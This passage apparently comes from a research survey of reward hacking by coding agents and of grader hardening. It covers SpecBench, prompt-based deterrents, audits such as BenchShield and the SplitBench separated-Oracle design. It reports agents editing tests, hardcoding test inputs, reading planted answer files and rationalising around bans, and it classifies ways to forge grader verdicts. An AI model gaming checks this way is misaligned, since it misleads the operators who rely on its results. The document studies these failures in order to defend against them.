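An agent can also fit its work to the visible tests without touching or searching for anything. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two test suites for each of 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests, which the agent may run as often as it likes, check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might use separate queries to check joining two tables and grouping rows, and a held-out test would do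 both in one query. The specification covers these combinations, so a program that meets it passes both suites.

If s_val is the pass rate on the visible tests and s_test the pass rate on the held-out ones, the gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied greatly. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points under three different search methods. The worst gap was 21 points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines. It reached 100 points above 25,000 lines, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out test. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

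More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse in later steps. With Codex, the method that always keeps the candidate with the best visible score produced the largest gap, as the earlier analysis of best-of-n would suggest. With OpenCode, a different agent program, the same method did better than a tree search, so the Codex result is not a general rule.

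Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far. Few people would dispute the label for one run, in which the agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would have the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused many of them. Thin testing probably contributed as well. The short and long tasks have about the same number of visible tests (53 and 54 on average), but the average reference program grows from 5,100 to 45,600 lines, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to about one.

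This also explains why stronger models look better in *SpecBench* and worse in *ImpossibleBench*. In *SpecBench*, a more skilled agent is better at building a program that really works, which closes the gap. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so more skill only makes an agent better at getting a false pass. An operator with only the visible suite would accept the faulty programs in either case, whatever the agent intended.

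Zhong and colleagues varied the agents' access to the tests while keeping the models and tasks the same. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. Part of that drop follows from the experiment's design, because an agent that cannot see an altered test cannot know which wrong answer would pass it. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures a similar loss. Models worked through a series of change requests to a codebase, building on earlier code written by either an agent or humans. The tests for the current request were always hidden, but in one condition the models could see the tests from earlier requests. Seeing these tests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points, whoever had written the earlier code. The tests helped the models avoid breaking working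 features and showed them names and conventions that later requests relied on. A system can therefore let agents use old tests to guide their search while keeping the new ones hidden for acceptance.

### Telling an agent not to cheat, and preventing it

The simplest defence is an instruction in the prompt. On the short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of tasks under a loose prompt and on 1 percent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. o3 still cheated on 33 percent under the strictest prompt. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording had much less effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

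Changing the prompt's wording can also fail altogether to reduce reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports, alongside METR's observations, that reward hacking occurred in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 percent when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* has the most systematic comparison. The researchers added one instruction at a time, each more specific than the last, and counted the runs in which an agent opened the planted files.

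| Agent's model | No added instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read the named folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

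For the first four models combined, the general warning reduced the rate from 33 to 18 percent, and the two most specific instructions reduced it to about 1 percent. The vaguer warnings clearly did not reduce Gemini's rate by much. It rose from 48 to 60 percent, though with about 87 runs in each condition, the rise could be chance. Even under the ban on the named folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that a rule against reading the files did not forbid running them.

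Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition because operators seldom know which shortcuts their environment contains. That is also the main weakness of relying on instructions. The most effective wording named the solution files or the folder, but an operator who knows about those files can remove them. For shortcuts nobody has noticed, operators can give only the general warning, and agents that received it still used the shortcut in nearly one run in five. If every task offered such a shortcut and runs were independent, an agent with that rate would have an 86 percent chance of using at least one shortcut over ten tasks.

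Mantas Mazeika, a *CheatBench* researcher, is more hopeful about instructions. He told IT Brew that simple rules such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating, because developers have trained models to follow instructions very closely. But he expects smarter models to find unintended ways around the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the institute asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

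Giving agents an acceptable way to fail may work better than adding another prohibition. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The agents' performance on solvable tasks fell only slightly.

Test files can be protected without the agent's cooperation. In the CAISI records, all five models edited test files on at least one SWE-bench Verified task, but no edit affected a verdict because the scoring system restored the original files before grading. Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of protection useful against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests. It was less effective against GPT-5 and o3, which also wrote code that handled the test cases differently from other inputs. Detecting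 such code requires hidden inputs or a reviewer.

Language models are unreliable reviewers. When Zhong and colleagues had models look for cheating in completed runs, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks, where a false acceptance would do more damage.

Each measure blocks only the routes to the answer that its designers thought of. Gui had to deal with the project's history, the storage beneath it, leftover temporary files and the network, any one of which could have exposed the answer if overlooked. In CAISI's own Cybench set-up, agents found an answer left in a configuration file. A general instruction takes very little effort to add and reduces attempts on the routes that remain open, so it is worth adding to an enforced gate. Blocking routes can also lead an agent back to the task. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3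 Flash tried to download the fix, searched the project's history for it, found nothing, and then worked out a repair from the code.

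## Audits of the graders in use

Gui could block the routes to the answer only because he knew where to look. An auditor can look for such routes without running an agent by listing everything a verdict depends on: the tests, the programs that run them, the files those programs read, the report they produce, and the services the agent may contact. Anything on the list that the agent can read or change is a possible route to a false pass.

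### Six classes of failure

Houlamy and colleagues collected attacks on graders from benchmark audits, studies of reward hacking, an incident report and older work on programming contests. They sorted the attacks into six classes by the property each one violates:

- *Disclosure of evaluation information* breaks secrecy, because the agent obtains expected answers, hidden tests or acceptance conditions.
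- *Forged observations* break the truth of the report, because the grader accepts a claim of success without checking it.
- *Tampering with acceptance checks* breaks the integrity of the tests, the scoring code, or the tools and files they depend on.
- *Cross-case interference* breaks the independence of test cases, because something left over from one case affects another.
- *Malicious evidence* breaks the safe handling of input, because the candidate's output disrupts the program that reads or judges it.
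- *Access-policy misuse* breaks the limits on what the agent may reach. The agent either contacts a forbidden destination or uses a permitted service for something the task doesn't need.

One attack can belong to several classes. The date function that accepts 29 February 2100 belongs to none of them, because the grading worked as intended but the tests were too weak.

### Seven designs compared

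Houlamy and colleagues rated seven existing designs against these classes. Inspect AI is a general evaluation framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR's Task Standard is a common format for agent tasks. The SWE-bench harness grades patches to real software projects, and SWE-Lancer grades freelance programming jobs. The other three are modes of Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench and the engineering benchmark DeepSWE.

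| Design | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Classes left open include |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually the sandbox the agent worked in | None completely |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's patch applied | Interference, malicious evidence |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container, with scoring under a separate user account | Interference, malicious evidence |
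| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | Forged observations, tampering, interference, malicious evidence |
| Harbor, shared container | The agent's container | The same four, plus access misuse |
| Harbor, separate verifier | A second container with the agent's patch applied | Forged observations, interference |
| Harbor, isolated workers | The verifier's container, under a restricted user account | None completely |

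"None completely" means that for some classes the design gives only partial protection, or leaves protection to each task's author. No design fully prevents the misuse of permitted services.

Inspect AI's scoring program runs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter it. But when it needs to run the agent's code, it usually does so in the sandbox the agent worked in, where any files, tools and processes the agent left behind could affect the measurements.

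Harbor's developers have gradually moved grading away from the agent. According to Harbor's documentation, a task's test script writes the score to a file inside the environment. In shared mode, that environment is the agent's own container. In May 2026, Harbor added a separate sandbox for the verifier, which receives only the files that the task declares. But a verifier in this sandbox cannot examine anything still running, such as a web server the agent set up.

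The isolated workers followed in October as an addition to Rewardkit, Harbor's checking toolkit. They run submitted code under an account with few rights. The expected answers stay in the same container as that code, protected by file permissions, and all of a task's test cases share the container. Each task's author decides whether to use a worker.

Houlamy and colleagues chose the classes themselves and rate their own framework, SplitBench, above all seven, but the frameworks' own code and documents confirm some of the weaknesses. The SWE-bench harness takes its verdict from the log of the test run, and according to a comment in its code, a patch can put false passes in that log. The harness catches only some of them. Harbor's design document for the workers warns that a grader that relies on the exit status of the submitted program is still unsafe.

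### Why a separate container is not enough

If a gate copies the repaired date function and the twenty tests into a clean container, it keeps out everything else the agent left in its workspace, but the test program still has to load and call the function. The agent's code then runs alongside the expected dates and the code that writes the report, so it may be able to read the dates and forge the report.

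A stronger container would not stop these attacks because, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, the attacks use access the benchmark itself grants. A virtual machine would only enforce the same access rules more reliably. SplitBench instead moves the expected answers and the comparison to an environment where the candidate never runs.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the effect of a separate container alone. They moved the verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into their own sandboxes and copied only the agent's output files across. They told three models to earn a pass without doing the task. The models worked unaided in one condition and could read the verifier's code in another.

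| Share of attempts that earned a false pass | Unaided, shared container | Unaided, separate container | With verifier's code, shared container | With verifier's code, separate container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 19.9% | 82.4% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.1% | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 19.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |

Separation more than halved the success of the two strongest unaided attackers, but it made little difference once a model could read the verifier's code. Access to the code is the realistic condition for a public benchmark, since anyone can download the verifier. A private verifier is closer to the unaided condition.

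These results probably understate what a separate container can do. The first version of each handoff was deliberately broad and typically included the agent's whole working directory, so it transferred much more than the intended answer. Some of the remaining successes also passed because the tests were weak, which no container can prevent.

### Tracing authority and information

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, automated the search for routes from the agent to the verdict. Their tool treats every evaluation as the same sequence of stages: set-up, the agent's work, the handoff of the candidate, the computation of the verdict, the collection of the score, and the release of results. It then examines a task before any agent has attempted it:

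1. From the task's files and the runtime's settings, it builds a graph. The points are files, programs and services, and the links are operations such as reading, writing and submitting.
2. It records who controls each resource: the agent, the grader or both. The task's author settles unclear cases but cannot delete a route that the tool has found.
3. It marks the sources of four kinds of influence, namely the agent's control, protected information, failures, and state left over from earlier runs. It follows each kind along the links.
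4. It reports a route whenever an influence arrives somewhere it doesn't belong, for instance when protected information reaches the agent.

Security engineers call this method taint analysis. If the agent can write to the folder that holds the date tests, its control spreads to the test files, then to the program that reads them, and then to the verdict. Some links require interpretation, such as judging whether a set-up file contains the answer. Language models propose those links, but they can only add links to the graph, not remove them.

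Zheng and colleagues group the possible violations into seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Requirement | A violation in the date example |
|---|---|---|
| I1 Observation integrity | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | The expected dates are in the workspace |
| I2 Authority integrity | The agent controls nothing that belongs to the grader | The agent can edit the tests |
| I3 Handoff integrity | Only declared work enters grading | An undeclared settings file travels with the repair |
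| I4 Reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's own output | The runtime reads the score from a file the agent owns |
| I5 Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests never count as passes | The test program crashes and the runtime records a pass |
| I6 Release and reset integrity | Logs and leftovers carry nothing improper into later runs | The next agent can read a log containing the expected dates |
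| I7 Semantic adequacy | Accepted evidence means what the task intends | The tests pass a function that accepts 29 February 2100 |

A model checker, which explores every state of a finite model, can test the first six as rules about the sequence of stages. Semantic adequacy has no such rule, so BenchShield only records it as a question for review. The formal check covers only the abstract model and does not show whether a real container enforces the permissions that the model assumes.

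### What isolation repairs

To find out which routes agents use, Zheng and colleagues collected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks. Human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them. The collection includes runs in which someone had deliberately elicited cheating, so this share is not a rate for ordinary work. Given only the task files, BenchShield found an average of 66 to 95 percent of the complete routes visible in those files in a single trial, depending on the benchmark, and 77 to 100 percent when the researchers pooled five trials.

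The researchers then worked out which routes each of six common protections would have closed if used alone. The separate verifier did best, closing the routes in 82 to 95 percent of the exposed tasks on each of the first four dimensions. Among the simpler measures, hiding the verifier's files until grading achieved most of the gain in observation integrity, and running the agent under an account with fewer rights closed about half of the routes on I1 and I2. Blocking the network closed only 2 percent, because the exploits in this collection were mostly local.

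None of the six protections improved failure handling or semantic adequacy. Failure handling depends on a rule inside the grader, and a rule that turns a crash into a pass will do so in any container. Semantic adequacy depends on what a result means, which restricting access doesn't change.

In one task, the agent must work out which telecom records belong to the same customer. Two runs earned full marks. In one, the agent built a method for grouping the records. In the other, it found the answers published online and submitted them in the required format. Both files arrived through the permitted channel, and neither recorded how the agent had produced it. A network block would have stopped the download, but the verifier still could not have distinguished an inferred answer from a copied one.

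Zheng and colleagues' figures of 82 to 95 percent do not contradict Zeng and colleagues' finding that Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 96 percent of attempts after separation, because the two studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues checked whether a protection would have closed routes that agents had already used. They did not rerun the agents, which might have found other routes. Zeng and colleagues' attackers faced the new arrangement and could adapt to it. The higher estimate is therefore a fair guide to how many known routes a separate verifier closes, but not to how well it withstands an attacker that keeps looking for others.

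### Wrong patches in training environments

Weak tests matter even more in reinforcement learning. If a model is rewarded for passing a test suite that accepts wrong patches, it learns to write wrong patches.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how often this can happen. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave a language model the reported issue, the tests and the start of the reference fix. The model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches against the tests and compared each one that passed with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on a set of inputs. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix.

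| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable, with a difference on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger model found more than twice as many hackable tasks in the same test suites, so a rate like this depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last column is the safer measure of wrong behaviour, because a patch can differ from the reference on an unrelated input and still be a valid repair. The sample is also narrow, since it consists of the first tasks in the dataset, all from two software projects.

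The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave a rate of 28.6 percent for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered it after finding that in three of the 14 tasks, the "exploit" had passed only because it was the correct fix. This mistake is easy to make, since 31 percent of the passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the reference fix turned out to be that fix. In R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, Rajan could say only that between two and four of 16 tasks were hackable, because he had kept just excerpts of the exploit files.

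Rajan also examined the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from 5,016 agent runs chosen because their patches passed the tests. He tested 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix, and 169 of them (19.4 percent) gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the issue. A language model classified 60 of these (6.9 percent of the patches tested) as wrong fixes and most of the rest as harmless variations, such as differences in ordering or formatting. One wrong fix loaded only 400 of a program's 589 components.

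A second model's review widened the range to 6.4–10.5 percent, depending on whether both reviewers had to agree. The rate was 5.4 percent in the runs used to train another model on R2E-Gym and 2.3 percent in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled any of these cases, so the evidence for differences in behaviour is stronger than the evidence that a fix was wrong.

### Open routes and the runs that use them

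*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. One of the nine was SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's reviewers had confirmed cheating in only seven of about 2,490 ordinary runs. That count is a lower bound, but the contrast shows the main limit of an audit, which can establish that agents could get a false pass but not that they do.

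Zeng and colleagues' separate audit has the same limit. They told three models to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks and found exploits in 409 of them, or 22 percent, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Benchmark maintainers can use these figures to see which graders need work, but the figures give little indication of how many leaderboard scores are false.

Rajan studied both deliberate attacks on DeepSWE's graders and wrong patches that passed them. Deliberate attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. A series of model reviews confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9 percent) from five leading models on the public leaderboard were wrong. Both counts are lower bounds, and one is out of tasks while the other is out of patches, but the second is much closer to what a user of the leaderboard needs to know.

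BenchShield tries to determine whether the agent exploited the grader in each run. While the agent works, software outside its control records events such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. The tool then reports that the run was clean, that a forbidden route existed but the agent did not use it, that the agent tried or used such a route, or that the evidence is inconclusive. It reached a definite verdict on 126 of 144 test runs, and 121 of those verdicts were correct. It marked none of the 60 exploit runs as clean, but it wrongly reported a violation in three honest runs. A language model that saw the agent's transcript but none of these records was right only 36 percent of the time. The exploit runs were replays from the collection that Zheng and colleagues had studied, so an unfamiliar exploit might be harder to recognise.

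An audit can also miss weaknesses, as Anderson warned about attempted break-ins. Rajan gave an attacking agent up to an hour per task on Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, and its attacks failed on all 61 tasks it finished. He then took correct results for 40 tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as by rescaling or shuffling the numbers, and sent them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. The attacking agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding the fault.

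## A grader built on separation, and its trials

In November 2026, Houlamy and colleagues presented SplitBench, an attempt to build a grader that is less open to attack. The agent works in one environment, its code runs in a second, and a program outside both environments holds the expected answers and issues the verdict. The researchers converted two public benchmarks to this design, compared its verdicts with those of the original graders, and had a language model attack the design.

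### From an edited interpreter to a verdict

One of the converted tasks, from DeepSWE, concerns ABS, a small scripting language. The agent must extend the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that it can step through a sequence. The expression "abcdef"[::2] takes every second character and should give "ace", and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5][::-1] should give the same numbers in reverse. Grading works as follows:

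1. The agent edits the interpreter's source code and can run it on any expression it likes. These runs guide its search but have no effect on the verdict.
2. After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench compares the folders meant to hold the work with their original contents. The changed files become the candidate. For this task, the comparison leaves out the interpreter's test files and its cache of compiled files.
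3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the original environment, builds the interpreter there once, and saves the result.
4. For each *case*, meaning one test or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, SplitBench starts a new environment from the saved copy. The Oracle, the trusted grader, releases the inputs for that case, such as "abcdef"[::2], without the expected values.
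5. A small program called an *adapter* runs the interpreter on each input and reports what came out. It does not judge the result.
6. SplitBench checks that the report has the agreed format and stays within size limits.
7. The Oracle compares the reported values with the expected ones, such as "ace". The attempt passes only if every case passes.

The original version of this task has 12 tests with 109 inputs. One of its test files contains the inputs, the expected values and the code that compares them, and it runs alongside the agent's code. The conversion needs an adapter of about 300 lines and an Oracle of 259 lines.

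The comparison takes place outside the container that runs the agent's code, so the report has to contain the correct outputs, not just a claim of success. Code that has taken over the whole environment can return any report, but it passes only if that report contains "ace" and every other expected value. If the tests are thorough and the inputs are new to the candidate, producing those values amounts to solving the task.

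SplitBench runs each case in a new environment, so one test cannot affect another. In one Terminal-Bench task, a single file has to work as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the file both ways in the same environment, where the first run can interfere with the second, while SplitBench uses a separate environment for each run.

Some tasks don't require the grader to run anything. In one, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads the file, up to a size limit, and compares the moves with the expected ones.

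### Trust, secrets and errors

The design relies on the isolation mechanism, in this case Docker containers, to enforce its boundaries. It also needs the benchmark's tests to be adequate and SplitBench's own components to copy files, read reports and control network access correctly. The agent can reach the outside world through only two of these components. One forwards its requests to the model provider and adds the access key itself, so the agent never holds the key. The other allows connections only to the websites that the task permits, but it cannot control what the agent does on those sites.

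Only the hidden data and a random seed, which the operator chooses for each run, must stay secret. The seed matters when a test draws random inputs, because an agent that knew the Oracle's code could otherwise predict them. Everything else can be public, including the Oracle's code, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. SplitBench also stores the evidence from each case, and the Oracle always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, so an operator can recompute any verdict later.

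Errors fall under fixed rules:

| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The candidate's environment crashes, runs out of time or memory, or returns a malformed report | The case fails |
| The candidate's report makes the Oracle crash, hang or request too much memory | The case fails |
| The container software itself fails | The attempt has no verdict |

Zheng and colleagues had found that isolation does not help with handling failures, and SplitBench handles them with separate rules, under which no error counts as a pass. These rules can fail a legitimate candidate that hits a time limit by bad luck, but a more lenient rule would reward candidates for breaking the grader.

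The agent receives no feedback from grading, because SplitBench reports only to the operator. The candidate sees the inputs, but it runs in an environment that has no network access and that SplitBench destroys when the case ends. SplitBench is an acceptance gate for the end of a run. A runtime that used it repeatedly during a search would have to decide how much of each verdict to return to the agent, because anything it returned would reveal something about the hidden tests.

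### Converting 202 tasks

Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to try to convert all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and all 113 in DeepSWE v1.1. For each task, one agent wrote the conversion and a second agent, the reviewer, looked for ways to break it. The two repeated this until the reviewer approved. The agents had to keep the original test cases and conditions exactly, so a conversion could not repair a weak test.

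Each conversion then had to meet four conditions:

- The reference solution supplied with the task passes both SplitBench and the original grader.
- A candidate that changes nothing fails both.
- Plausible wrong solutions get the same verdict from both.
- Attacks written for the task all fail under SplitBench.

The agents wrote 429 of these attacks. The original graders accepted 230 (54 percent), and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 acceptances are good evidence against the original graders, but little can be concluded about SplitBench from its result because the study included a conversion only if it rejected every attack in its set.

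The reviewing agents asked for corrections to 173 of the 180 successful conversions and found at least one security problem in 67, more than a third. In one of those, a candidate could make the Oracle exhaust the host machine's memory, so the researchers put a memory limit on every Oracle. Moving the grader out of the agent's reach doesn't make it secure on its own, because the code that reads hostile reports can still have security problems.

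A typical conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. All 180 would have cost about $3,000. These figures exclude the coordinating agents and changes made to conversions after the researchers revised the rules.

### The tasks left out

The 22 tasks that did not convert came almost entirely from Terminal-Bench:

| Outcome | Terminal-Bench | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
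| Converted | 68 | 112 |
| Needs special privileges or system folders | 5 | 0 |
| Sets a speed target | 4 | 0 |
| Asks for a running process | 3 | 0 |
| Puts the result outside any folder SplitBench can capture | 2 | 0 |
| Exceeds the size limit for a converted task | 4 | 0 |
| Needs more than the researchers' machine could provide | 1 | 0 |
| Reference solution fails the original tests | 1 | 1 |
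| Safeguards stopped the converting model | 1 | 0 |

The design itself rules out 14 of these. The Oracle is built on the assumption that the candidate controls everything in its environment, so it can use only outputs that it can check itself. It cannot measure speed, because the candidate could falsify the timing. It also cannot determine how a program reached its result or evaluate effects that do not appear in the program's outputs.

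SplitBench also cannot grade tasks that need network access during grading, that require the grader to send signals to a program or change its clock, or that depend on a property across several fresh runs. Because it carries over little more than file contents, it loses servers the agent left running and most details of file ownership and permissions. Many tasks for agents that operate a browser or a desktop computer raise the same difficulty, because their outcome is the state of a running system.

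These limits matter more for an ordinary agent runtime than one would expect from the 89 percent conversion rate. A team can use this kind of grader when it asks an agent to repair a function, but it needs another kind of check when it asks the agent to configure a live server or make a program faster.

### Agreement with the original graders

A secure grader is of little use if it misjudges honest work. To test for this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt all 180 tasks, twice under SplitBench and twice under the original graders. They then ran the other grader on the files from each attempt, so that both graders judged the same work.

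The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7 percent. The 18 disagreements came from eight tasks. In 12 of the disagreements, the agent had changed the tests to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile. SplitBench used the original tests, while the native grader ran the tests as the agent had left them. In five others, all on one task, the tests crashed and the native grader recorded a pass. The last involved a candidate that gave different results from run to run.

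So using a fixed copy of the tests changed about one verdict in a hundred, even though nobody had told these agents to cheat.

The 98.7 percent figure excludes some attempts. The researchers left out five tasks whose original tests check something a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server. Seven more comparisons are missing because an error in two conversions rejected files containing symbolic links (files that point to other files). Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2 percent. Another 19 comparisons are missing for other reasons, including tests that hung under both graders.

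The tasks were also about as hard as before. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two native runs, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT passed 142 in both native runs, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The median working time barely changed for either agent.

Agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, though. Both graders apply the same conditions, so if a test is too weak to catch a mistake, both will usually accept the mistake.

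### 307 attempts to fool the grader

In the security test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried twice to pass each converted task without solving it. In one attempt it had a description of SplitBench's design (limited knowledge), and in the other it also had the task's adapter and the Oracle's code (full knowledge). It never had the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, leaving 307.

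| | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because of weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Sixty-four attempts (21 percent) passed. Two agents classified each pass separately and disagreed about only one. The researchers reviewed every classification.

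Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 passes, accepting work that did not do what the task asked. The original graders also accepted 40 of these 47 candidates and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack. Weak tests affected 29 of the 68 converted tasks in Terminal-Bench, but only five of 112 in DeepSWE. Several of the weak Terminal-Bench tests check only one fixed input or a few features of an output file, so passing them is only weak evidence that the program works in general.

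Twelve passes relied only on answers that were already public. Both benchmarks have published their tests and solutions, and a model may have seen them in training or may find them on an allowed website. A grader cannot make published answers secret again, so the remedy is to write new tests and keep them private.

The three faked implementations gave the Oracle acceptable outputs without the code that the task had asked for. All three attackers had full knowledge. They could work out some of the expected outcomes, such as an error for a certain kind of input, from the task description and the Oracle's code, so hiding the answers offered little protection. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes an environment for training agents, makes the related point that separate grading sandboxes limit what submitted work can do while it runs, but not what it contains.

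The last two passes came from errors in the conversions. One conversion did not grade the server the task asked for, and the other had an expected answer in a comment in the Oracle's code. The reviewing agents had approved both conversions. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful person would have noticed the errors, and they recommend human review of each conversion for any benchmark that skips an attack campaign like theirs.

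The researchers also tried the attacker on the original graders. Safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, and 71 of the 96 that finished earned a false pass. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 candidates when it regraded them. The false-pass rate was 74 percent under the original graders and 21 percent under SplitBench. This favours the new design, but too many attempts are missing for the difference to be a reliable measure of the improvement.

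### What zero in 307 supports

If each attempt had probability r of exploiting a flaw in SplitBench, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no such success in 307 attempts would be

(1 − r)^307

This falls to 5 percent when r is about 1 percent. So, with 95 percent confidence, the success rate for attempts like these is at most about 1 percent. For the 168 attempts with full knowledge, the upper limit is about 1.8 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would be serious for a gate that faced many attempts.

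The attempts were not fully independent either. Claude Opus 5.5 made them all, with the same instructions and at most two tries per task, so they may all have missed the same flaw. The same model had also written and reviewed the conversions, and an attacker tends to overlook weaknesses that its own model missed as a reviewer. A different model or an experienced human might find flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 missed.

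The instructions narrowed the test further by telling the attacker not to escape its container, attack the network components or the host machine, send data to outside services, or gain extra privileges. The researchers added these limits because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. They separately reviewed the container settings and the code for the network components, but the zero result is no evidence of how well the isolation layer would withstand an attack.

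Another exception is inside the grader. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing features, and some tasks have thousands. Converting each one by hand would have been a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions still accept the test program's own report of whether each regression test passed. A candidate can falsify those reports, but it can't pass by doing that alone, because the Oracle still checks the values from tests of the new feature. However, a candidate that added the feature and broke something else could hide the damage, which would be a serious false acceptance for a team about to release a patch.

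What counts as a flaw in SplitBench is also debatable. Houlamy and colleagues put the faked implementations in a separate category because the Oracle checks only outputs, and they leave each task's author to set conditions that such a candidate would fail. Someone who cares whether the requested code exists could reasonably count these fakes as failures of the design. Counted that way, the attacker succeeded in three of 168 attempts with full knowledge. The original graders rejected all three candidates, but only because the attacker had tailored them to SplitBench.

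The evidence supports fairly well the narrower claim that keeping the answers and the comparison outside the candidate's environment stops the candidate from passing merely by reporting success. For tests judged by value, this follows from the design, and the trials revealed no mistake in SplitBench's own code that undermined it. The 64 false passes still matter to an operator, because a wrong candidate that passes does the same damage whether the fault lies in the grader or in the tests.

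### Rebuilding from source in a second container

SplitBench needs an Oracle for every task, and an adapter for every task in which it runs the agent's code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement for long programming projects. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps each, and each step builds on the code the agent wrote in earlier steps. For example, an agent might build an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then upgrade it one version at a time to 5.5.

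Many steps include public tests that the agent can run as it works. After each step, a verifier in a separate container grades a copy of the workspace:

1. It builds the program again from the agent's source code, ignoring any finished program the agent left behind.
2. It runs the build and the resulting program under an account with few rights, which can neither read the expected outputs nor change the file that holds the score.
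3. It stops all the agent's processes before it calculates the score.
4. It gives the step zero if the build fails, if any group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading takes too long.

The count of test cases guards against the empty test run described earlier. The low-privilege account protects the answers, but they remain in the container with the agent's code. If that code gained full control of the container, it could read the answers and write its own score. In SplitBench, control of the candidate's container doesn't give access to the answers or the score.

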